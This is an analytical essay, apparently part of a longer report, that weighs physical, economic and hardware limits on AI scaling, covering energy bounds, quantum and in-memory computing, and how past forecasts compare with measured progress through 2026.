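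Spending is more likely than hardware to limit scaling. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $525 billion in five years and $22 trillion in eight, a large part of the output of the United States economy. If spending levelled off while chips kept improving by 49% a year, scaling would slow sharply but continue, and the next tenfold increase in training compute would take almost six years.

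### Coveney and Succi on reliability

Peter Coveney of University College London and Sauro Succi of the Italian Institute of Technology go further in *The Wall Confronting Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that because the exponents of scaling laws are small, scaling cannot by any reasonable measure make language models reliable enough for science.

With Kaplan's exponent of about 0.05, cutting the loss to a tenth would take 10²⁰ times the computation. By comparison, the error in an average of independent random measurements falls as the square root of their number, so 100 times as many measurements cut it to a tenth. Coveney and Succi suggest that the small exponents come from the same mechanism that lets networks learn so much. Networks turn bell-curve inputs into outputs where extreme values are more common, and this may also make errors accumulate. They consider this explanation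 likely but do not prove it.

The size of the obstacle depends on the exponent relating loss to computation. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an exponent of about 0.18 for the part of the loss above the floor, so cutting that part to a tenth takes roughly 400,000 times the computation. This is still far too expensive for anyone to do soon, which supports the argument that pretraining alone is a poor way to get very low error rates.

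But developers have other ways to reduce errors, such as the voting used to solve the million-step Tower of Hanoi. Scaling laws for pretraining don't describe that improvement. On an unfamiliar scientific question, a model may well repeat the same mistake in every vote, so a proof checker or an experiment has to catch it. Coveney and Succi's argument applies to a model that answers without voting or external checks.

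They also repeat a warning from the mathematicians Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo that larger datasets contain more accidental correlations. This is true, but as in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the noise in any particular correlation shrinks as the dataset grows, so a model has less reason to rely on an accidental one.

### Whether the transformer is near the optimum

Dettmers argues that a network has to process information locally and bring in relevant information from further away. A transformer does the first with the small network in each layer and the second with attention. He considers the transformer "close to physically optimal" because it combines the simplest way of doing each, and he expects very little from alternatives.

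The essay doesn't derive an optimum to compare the transformer with. The Hong–Kung bound covers only the data movement in matrix multiplication, and no known theorem gives the minimum computation for learning a language. A design could use hardware almost perfectly and still learn much less from each operation than another design.

The claim that transformers are close to optimal also depends on what counts as a transformer. DeepSeek's compressed attention cache is a tenth of the original size, and a mixture of experts can skip most of its parameters for each token. If these are still transformers, a design can be close to optimal and still leave room for tenfold improvements. State-space models go further and replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. Dettmers thinks they offer minimal gains because they tackle the same problem as attention. State-space models were already in use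 in real systems when he and Fu debated their essays in January 2026, according to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

Training methods have been improving quickly in any case. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same performance. Epoch AI estimates that the requirement halves every eight months, or falls about 2.8-fold a year. Another study found a fall of about threefold, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed fourfold. Patel and Han's experiments with small models suggest a slower rate, about 1.9-fold a year. Most of that came from better data rather than better network designs, which partly supports Dettmers. But developers can still improve the data even if the architecture is near its optimum.

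### One or two years of scaling

In December 2025, Dettmers wrote that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" before further improvement became physically infeasible. His essay includes no calculation for this estimate. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, but developers could still buy more racks if that happened.

The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Together they had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

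The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Meta plans to reach 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028, just after Dettmers's two years end. If all of Hyperion worked on one training run for three months at 40% utilisation, it could do about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 16 bits, almost 300 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's plan may fail, or it may use the site mainly for inference, but a run of that size is physically feasible.

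### Landauer's limit

Dettmers compares computers with brains, which he says cannot grow any larger because the body could not supply the energy, and he thinks digital computation is close to a similar limit. Physics does set a minimum for the energy that computation needs. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release heat, because it turns two possible states into one and the lost disorder has to go somewhere. The minimum energy is

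$$E = kT\ln 2 = (1.38\times10^{-23})\times 300\times 0.693 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\text{ joules}$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins, here about room temperature. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses this to estimate the maximum energy efficiency of chips. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought adds a few more for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It puts current chips at about 10¹³, so the limit is about 3 million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The H100 does about 2.8 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule, which would make the gap slightly larger.

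For any practical chip, though, the gap is probably much smaller. Heat makes electrons move at random, so a signal needs about 35 times kT, or 50 times Landauer's minimum, to keep errors down to one in 10¹⁵. Ordinary circuits throw that energy away after using the signal. Ten erasures per operation is also optimistic. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two 8-bit whole numbers first forms 64 one-bit products and then combines them in more than 50 small adders, discarding intermediate results.

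Memory is an even greater obstacle. Fetching a byte from HBM takes about 24 picojoules. At 911 operations per byte, the ratio needed to keep Rubin's arithmetic units fully used, that is 0.026 picojoules per operation. Even if arithmetic took no energy, a chip like this could not exceed 3.8 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only about four times Forethought's figure for current chips. To exceed that limit, engineers would have to reduce the energy per byte or reuse each byte more often. By the Hong–Kung bound, reusing each byte 1,000 times as often requires a million times as much fast memory. Dettmers's point about data movement is much stronger than his claim that chips have stopped improving.

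In 2023, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI made a more realistic estimate of the maximum energy efficiency of chips made with today's kind of transistor. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors and charge wires and the energy lost to leaking current, which gave a ceiling of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. If efficiency kept rising by 40% a year, chips would reach that ceiling around 2039.

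### Forethought's estimate of the room left

Forethought uses these limits to ask how far AI could progress if people, money and regulation weren't constraints. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for how efficiently software uses it, so halving the computation that software needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room | Main assumption |
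|---|---|---|
| Better chips of the current kind | 2 orders of magnitude | Epoch AI's 200-fold estimate |
| Chips near Landauer's limit | 6 in total | About 10 bit erasures per operation |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and solar power raises energy supply 3,000-fold |
| Better software | 12 | Training can become far more efficient than human learning |

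Forethought calls this a rough research note and says progress could slow long before reaching any of these limits. AI has already used some of the room for growth. Forethought assumed that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, but by late 2025 AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, around 1% of average world demand.

The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Forethought starts with an estimate that a human brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP of learning in a lifetime. It assumes that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, by extending the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the two were equally capable, the brain would be 5 orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives on focused study and because evolution probably didn't find the best learning method. The total is 9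 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

Each of these steps is open to challenge. Estimates of how many FLOP a brain's activity is worth differ by several orders of magnitude. The calculation also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brains people are born with. The further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are a judgement unsupported by measurement.

The training computation assumed for GPT-6 now looks too high. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-6 Astra, but 100,000 Blackwell chips running for three months at 40% utilisation would do only about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16 bits. With 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap between the model and the brain would be about 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and Forethought's estimate for software would fall from 12 to about 10.

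## Whether quantum or brain-like hardware would escape the limits

Many of the limits in the last few sections apply to conventional chips, so a different kind of computer might avoid them. Some sceptics, including Dettmers in an earlier essay, have suggested that only quantum computing could suffice. A quantum computer would need to reduce the number of steps in a calculation. Others look to brain-like chips, which process data where they store it and would reduce the time or energy each step takes.

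### What a quantum computer does

The quantum bits, or qubits, of a quantum computer can be in a superposition, a combination of all possible answers. But measuring them gives only one answer, at random, which is no better than guessing. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* criticises the popular description of a quantum computer as trying every possible answer at once.

To gain an advantage, a quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel and leave the right one, as Aaronson (2008) explains in *The Limits of Quantum Computers*. Each possible outcome has an amplitude, a number that can be negative, and the square of the amplitude is the probability of seeing that outcome. If two paths lead to the same outcome with amplitudes of ½ and −½, they cancel and the outcome never occurs.

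In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors an n-digit number in about n² steps, while the best known conventional method takes exponentially longer. It works because factoring reduces to finding the period of a certain repeating sequence, which quantum interference can pick out. NP-hard problems have no known structure of this kind.

Without such structure, the gain is much smaller. To find a coin hidden in one of N boxes, a conventional computer must open about half of them on average. Lov Grover's quantum algorithm needs only about √N steps. It starts with an amplitude of 1/√N for every box, and each step adds roughly 2/√N to the amplitude of the box with the coin. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can only look in boxes.

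Grover's algorithm therefore cuts a search of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities to about 2⁵⁰ steps. The table is based on assumed speeds of 10¹⁵ steps per second for a conventional machine and one step every 10 microseconds for a quantum one. The quantum figure comes from *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023), which assumes that a single operation on a future quantum computer takes that long.

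| Possibilities | Conventional search | Grover's search |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁰ | 19 minutes | 3 hours |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40 million years | 360 years |
| 2¹²⁸ | 10¹⁶ years | 6 million years |
| 2²⁰⁰ | 5 × 10³⁷ years | 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

Grover's algorithm speeds up brute-force search on a quantum computer, but the search time still grows exponentially, doubling with every two extra bits instead of every one. Searching the 2^(16 billion) possible settings of a billion 16-bit parameters would take 2^(8 billion) steps. Gradient descent trains a network without having to do this search.

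In practice, a square-root speed-up helps even less than the table suggests, because checking each possibility takes many operations. Hoefler and colleagues imagined a quantum computer with 10,000 error-corrected qubits that could do about 10,500 16-bit multiplications per second, compared with 550 trillion for a conventional chip built for the purpose. For the quantum computer to overtake the chip within two weeks, each check could take no more than 0.2 multiplications, whereas running Chinchilla for a single token takes 140 billion operations. If the conventional method needed the fourth power of the number of steps the quantum computer needs, instead of the square, each check could take up to 2.8 million multiplications.

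### Getting the data in

A quantum computer would also make the memory wall far worse for machine learning, because it would first have to load a lot of ordinary data. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their hypothetical quantum machine could read 1 gigabit per second, compared with 10,000 for one conventional chip. The quantum machine would need over nine minutes to read the 70 GB model that an H100 reads in 21 milliseconds.

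Loading data can also cancel a real speed-up. In 2008 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found a quantum algorithm that solves certain systems of linear equations exponentially faster than known conventional methods. But the algorithm assumes the computer can already query the equations in superposition, and it produces a quantum state instead of a list of numbers. Hoefler and colleagues point out that the exponential gain disappears if the computer has to load the equations from ordinary memory or output the whole solution. They expect quantum computers to be useful for "big compute" on small data, especially in chemistry and materials science.

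For a while, recommendation systems seemed to be an exception. Their data is a table of how much each user likes each product, and most users fall into a few types. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash designed a quantum algorithm that could recommend a product without reading the whole table, and specified a data structure for loading the data.

Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, set out to prove that no conventional algorithm could match the quantum recommendation algorithm, but found one that is only polynomially slower. The data structure that helps a quantum computer load the table of user preferences also lets a conventional computer pick entries at random, with probability proportional to their squares. This favours the entries that matter most, so the algorithm can estimate the main types of user from a small sample of rows and draw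 a recommendation from that estimate. The apparent exponential advantage had come from comparing the quantum algorithm with conventional algorithms that lacked the same access to the data.

Researchers have since "dequantised" many other algorithms in this way. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proved how much of the quantum advantage remains in the worst case. Where a quantum computer needs about ρ queries to the data, a conventional one needs about ρ⁴, where ρ² is roughly the number of independent patterns in the data. If ρ is 1,000, the quantum computer needs about a thousand queries and the conventional one about a trillion. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the main result.

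Hoefler and colleagues estimate that a fourth-power gap could be useful. But the proof leaves out the steps needed to load the data, and in the hardest cases the matrix has about ρ⁴ entries. Loading it would take about as many steps as the whole conventional calculation, so the quantum computer would need to reuse the data many times to have an advantage.

### Recent results in favour of quantum learning

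Some newer results do show exponential advantages. Lewis, Gilboa and McClean (2025), in *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions*, studied artificial neurons whose output rises and falls like a wave as the weighted sum of their inputs grows. Gradient descent needs exponentially many gradient samples to learn the weights, for the same reason as with parity. A quantum computer can find the weights efficiently by detecting the wave's frequency. But it needs the examples as quantum states that combine many of them in superposition, and ordinary datasets don't come in that form.

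In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025) used a 68-qubit processor at Google to learn patterns in strings of bits and generate new strings. A conventional computer can do the training efficiently but, under standard conjectures, cannot efficiently generate the strings. The researchers built these patterns to be hard for conventional computers, so the result does not show an advantage on text or images.

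*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) came closer to everyday machine learning. Its algorithm reads one sample at a time, uses it to rotate the quantum state slightly and then discards it, so it never stores the whole dataset. The paper proves that, for certain classification tasks with D features, the quantum computer's size needs to grow only as a power of log D. A conventional machine limited to about D^0.99 units of memory cannot do the same task with the same number of samples. The proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture about complexity. In simulations on film reviews and gene-activity data, fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits replaced between ten thousand and a million times as much conventional memory.

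The advantage is in memory rather than time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional computer with enough memory to hold the data takes about as long and may be faster. That much memory is easy to provide in their examples, where 60 million 32-bit numbers (a million times 60) take up 240 MB. The proofs cover only simple linear methods on sparse data, not deep networks.

Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, tested a version of the method that prepares the quantum circuits in advance. For just eight short synthetic DNA sequences and 1,024 samples, the circuits were 418,000 to 962,000 gates deep, too deep for current quantum computers. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that recent random-sampling experiments used a few thousand quantum operations and that broad practical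 advantage will take 10⁹ to 10¹².

### Computing inside the memory

Brain-like designs reduce data movement. Groq and Cerebras chips already keep a model's parameters in memory on the processor. In an analogue in-memory chip, the memory cells do the multiplication. Each cell stores a parameter as a conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. When the chip applies an input as a voltage, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so the total current gives the weighted sum without the chip having to fetch the parameters.

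*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) describes a prototype from IBM and Micron that computes inside the flash memory where the weights are stored. It holds about 25 million weights in 48 stacked tiers and takes 360 nanoseconds per tier, so it could use every weight once in about 17 microseconds. To match that, a conventional processor would have to read 4-bit weights at about 0.7 TB per second, roughly a fifth of an H100's memory bandwidth. The prototype's circuitry occupies about 5 square millimetres.

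The prototype also shows the drawbacks. Each cell has 16 levels, but errors reduce the effective precision to between 3 and 4 bits. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 96.0% on a test with ten categories and from 79.8% to 76.6% on one with a hundred. To change the weights, the chip must erase a whole block of cells and then program them one by one. This is acceptable for a finished model but poorly suited to training, which changes every weight at each step, or to a KV cache, which grows with every token.

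Manufacturing is difficult too, because manufacturers have to bond the logic chip to a custom memory wafer through copper contacts a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. At the prototype's density, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 17 chips the size of an A100. The prototype's energy efficiency of 4.2 trillion operations per joule is only 1.5 times the H100's peak, although an H100 limited by memory bandwidth falls far short of that peak.

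Digital chips can keep memory beside the arithmetic without these analogue errors. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack built from 288 IBM NorthPole cards, with a total memory bandwidth of 3.7 petabytes (million GB) per second, equal to that of about 1,100 H100s. The rack used 30 kilowatts to run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, generating a token every 2.8 milliseconds for each user.

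Memory bandwidth was probably no longer the main bottleneck. At 4 bits, the model's parameters take up 4 GB, and reading them all would take only about 0.3 milliseconds even if the cards worked one after another. Much of the remaining time may have been spent passing results between cards. The design also needs a lot of hardware for a small model, since the whole rack can hold only one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model.

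### Spikes and light

Neuromorphic chips copy another feature of the brain. Their artificial neurons send a signal, or spike, only when they have something to pass on, so inactive neurons use little energy. Patel and Singh describe Darwin Monkey, a Chinese system that has over 2 billion neurons and 100 billion connections and uses about 2,000 watts. The human brain has roughly 40 times as many neurons and a thousand times as many connections.

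Brain-like chips can run language models. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a model running on several of Intel's Loihi 2 chips used up to ten times less energy than on edge GPUs and had four times the throughput. However, edge GPUs are small processors built for devices rather than data centres, and the model's weights could take only three values.

Optical chips multiply by changing the strength of light as it passes through them. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes one that ran a four-layer language model to sort news articles by topic. The model's accuracy was 0.905, compared with 0.930 for the electronic version. The chip could multiply only 16 × 16 matrices, so it had to process larger ones in pieces, and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would take 65,536 pieces. The paper also reports training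 a network on the chip, but only to compute XOR, a function of two bits.

*ENLighten* (2025) identifies this constant reuse as one reason that large transformers are hard to run on optical chips. Another is the energy needed to move data and convert it between electricity and light. Optical arithmetic is also imprecise. *Omni-Photonic Base Station* (2026) puts the precision of a common design at 6 to 8 bits, which temperature, ageing and manufacturing differences can change by 1 or 2 bits.

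### Whether AI needs a brain-like computer

*The Dimensionality Gap* (Mishra, 2026) argues that the structure of conventional chips is poorly suited to brain-scale computation. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, each connected to some 7,000 others, and runs on 20 watts. The paper derives three barriers to simulating it on conventional chips.

The first comes from geometry. A cut through a solid block of N neurons has room for about N^(2/3) connections, while a cut through a flat chip with N units has room for only N^(1/2). Signals that could cross the brain at the same time therefore have to cross the chip one after another, and the congestion grows as N^(1/6). For the brain, this factor is about 66, not the 660 that Mishra gives.

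The second barrier is bandwidth. If each neuron fires once per second on average and each connection needs 8 bytes of data per spike, the simulation has to move

$$8.6\times10^{10}\times 7{,}000\times 8 \approx 4.8\times10^{15}\text{ bytes per second}$$

Moving that much data would take 1,400 H100s running at peak bandwidth, which is a small cluster by current standards. The simulation would access memory in a scattered pattern, however, and Mishra estimates that GPUs then achieve only 1% to 10% of their peak bandwidth. This raises the requirement to between 14,000 and 140,000 H100s, still well within the size of the largest AI data centres.

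The third barrier, energy, is more serious. Mishra overstates the energy for arithmetic by assuming that an H100 does 10¹³ operations per second, about a hundredth of its 16-bit peak. But at 24 picojoules per byte, moving the data alone would take about 115 kilowatts, nearly 6,000 times the brain's power.

All of these requirements come from copying the brain neuron by neuron, which language models don't do. Kimi K3 has about 3 trillion parameters, compared with the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, and it doesn't simulate spikes. AI systems on conventional chips have beaten the best Go players and proved major theorems without imitating human biology. Mishra accepts that deep learning may not need brain-like hardware and that a large enough cluster could overcome all three barriers.

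People can still learn some skills from far fewer examples than a neural network needs, and their hardware may be part of the reason. But nobody has shown that this ability depends on spikes or three-dimensional wiring. The brain runs on 20 watts, so much more efficient hardware is physically possible. That matters for the cost of AI even if conventional chips can eventually match everything the brain does.

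## How predicted ceilings have compared with measured progress

People have predicted for years that the limits of conventional computers would soon stop AI from improving, and some of these predictions are now old enough to check. Their exact wording matters because a forecast without a date or a quantity is almost impossible to prove wrong.

### Dettmers on physical limits

Tim Dettmers, posting on the forum LessWrong as tim_dettmers, wrote that human-level AI, or AGI, "will be physically impossible with classical computers". The comment probably dates from 2020, since he mentions writing about the subject five years earlier and his blog post comparing brains with deep learning appeared in 2015. He argued that nobody can build structures smaller than atoms, that a chip can dissipate only so much heat per unit of area, that signals can't travel faster than light, and that larger on-chip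 memories are slower. He expected hardware to reach all these limits "within a couple of years", and thought that models would then "not improve much further".

This near-term prediction failed, as both hardware and models have kept improving. He also allowed for "two orders of magnitude of additional capability", plus one or two more from designs such as mixtures of experts. Capability has no agreed unit, so this is too vague to score. If he meant training computation, growth since GPT-3 has far exceeded the first two orders of magnitude but not the maximum of four. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the largest estimate for any model today is about 3,000 times that, or 3.5 orders of magnitude. At the recent rate of growth, training computation would reach the maximum in less than a year.

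The claim that AGI is impossible is untested. Dettmers defined AGI as a system that makes no "silly" mistakes and responds as reasonably as a competent person, and current models don't meet that standard. He said that if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average, he would roughly agree with another forecaster in the thread who expected it.

### Two forecasts about cost

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues collected results from more than a thousand papers in fields such as image recognition and translation. They concluded that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable" and that further progress would need far more efficient methods. They projected that cutting the error rate on ImageNet from 11.5% to 5% would cost around $100 billion.

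Their forecast was partly right. Developers found much more efficient methods, but they also paid for a 3,000-fold increase in computation. The ImageNet projection is hard to test. Google's CoCa model reached an error rate of 9.0% in 2022, but Curtis Northcutt and colleagues had estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in the test images were wrong. These label errors may put an error rate of 5% out of reach regardless of computation.

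Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University argued in *AI and Compute* (2022) that the growth of training runs was unsustainable. The computation used to train record-breaking models had doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, or grown 11.5-fold a year. They projected that, at this rate, a single run would cost more than the entire output of the United States economy by 2026, and concluded that AI could not rely exclusively on more computing power for the next decade.

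Their forecast was partly right. Cost slowed scaling, and that trend ended long before it reached such costs. But the computation used for training still grew fast. GPT-6 Astra used almost 2,000 times as much as Gopher, which DeepMind had announced a month before their report.

### Marcus on a wall

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) revisits his March 2022 article, in which he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He argued then that predicting words is not the same as genuine comprehension, and that scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever". Neither point comes with a date or a test, so the forecast is too vague to score.

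By 2025 he had made his claim more specific, writing that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI and that more data and computation no longer brought the massive returns they once had. He doubted that letting models reason for longer would be enough to rescue the approach, because companies were demonstrating longer reasoning mainly in mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers.

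One of Marcus's examples was Grok 3, which Elon Musk said had used 15 times the computation of Grok 2. It still made many mistakes, and one of its answers to Marcus described an earthquake in Montana that had not happened. But the scaling law predicts a better model that still makes many mistakes, because with the corrected Chinchilla constants, 15 times the computation should remove only about 39% of the reducible loss.

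The 2025 forecast was partly right. According to OpenAI's later figures, its pretraining loss had barely moved for two years when Marcus wrote. But the loss soon began to fall quickly, and reasoning models achieved far more than he expected. Some optimists were wrong too. Marcus quotes Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who declared in 2022 that "it's all about scale now". Soon afterwards, OpenAI entered a period in which most of its progress came from sources other than scale. Marcus also quotes Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025.

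### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI made the most precise of these forecasts in 2024, when it wrote that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP "will likely be feasible" by the end of the decade. It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several sites across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
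| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The forecast will remain untested until 2030. Even then, it could be right if nobody has attempted such a run, because it concerns only what is feasible. Several of the ranges start below 2 × 10²⁹, so a shortfall in power, chips or data would not be very surprising.

Training compute has so far grown roughly on schedule. Our World in Data, which publishes Epoch AI's estimates, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the largest known training run, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030. But GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and the record grew only about threefold a year between GPT-4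 and GPT-6 Astra. At that slower rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031.

These figures are rough. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives a margin of error of a factor of 3 for Epoch AI's most confident estimates and a factor of 31 for its most speculative ones. A tenfold error would move the 2030 date by about a year and a half. The totals also include training after pretraining, so GPT-6 Astra's pretraining used somewhat less than 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

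The total capacity of the world's AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* adds that growth in quarterly sales has slowed since a surge in 2023. If total capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030 would need about 2.6 times the share of the world's chip-time that GPT-6 Astra needed. Epoch AI's forecast partly allows for this by assuming that training runs will become three times as long.

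### Whether loss is still falling

In December 2026, Kaplan posted the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models, including some the company had not released. The table uses the values in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. The last column is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
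|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

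Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year until February 2025 and by about 0.031 a year after that. Without the unreleased model, the later rate would be about 0.024. Either way, the acceleration is far smaller than the sevenfold one that Cotra and colleagues found at OpenAI from February 2026.

OpenAI's losses are on a different scale, because each company uses its own test text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. 机器之心 gives 0.902 for o3, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

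Some of the flat stretch in OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures might not correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and the loss per token could stay level while the model improved. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the measurement explains the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

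The falling losses are strong evidence against a plateau, but they don't show whether loss still follows a scaling law. Raschka wanted a graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, and Anthropic's data needs one too, because its chart also shows only dates.

If GPT-6.2 Astra took about as much computation as GPT-6 Astra, it used about 47 times as much as GPT-4. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.18, its reducible loss (the part above the floor) should be roughly half of GPT-4's. The published losses fit this if OpenAI's floor is about 0.61. If better algorithms were also worth a threefold increase in computation each year, the losses would fit a floor of about 0.71 instead. Outsiders know neither the floor nor the computation used for most of these models, so almost any scaling law could fit the published losses.

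### Measures of ability

Pretraining loss is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do after further training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (0.876) than o3 but scored only 137. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had equal losses, but their scores were more than ten points apart.

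Epoch AI calculates its own version of the index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the two before. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Anthropic's version gives the same model 179.4, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

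The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but for models released in 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI's analysis of the METR data found a smaller acceleration of 40%, beginning in October 2024, so the size of the change depends on the method used to fit the trend.

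ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The 100% score also reflects the software around the model, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

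### Results in mathematics

Mathematics provides the most striking evidence against a low ceiling on ability. In November 2026, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that the main result was verified in Lean, a proof-checking language.

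The systems had different amounts of human help. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on about one in eleven, with little human help. Google DeepMind's agents proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital.

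The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so an exhaustive search could not have found these results. However, Marcus named mathematics among the favourable fields because computers can check the answers, so the proofs are weaker evidence about problems whose answers are hard to check.

### Where the progress came from

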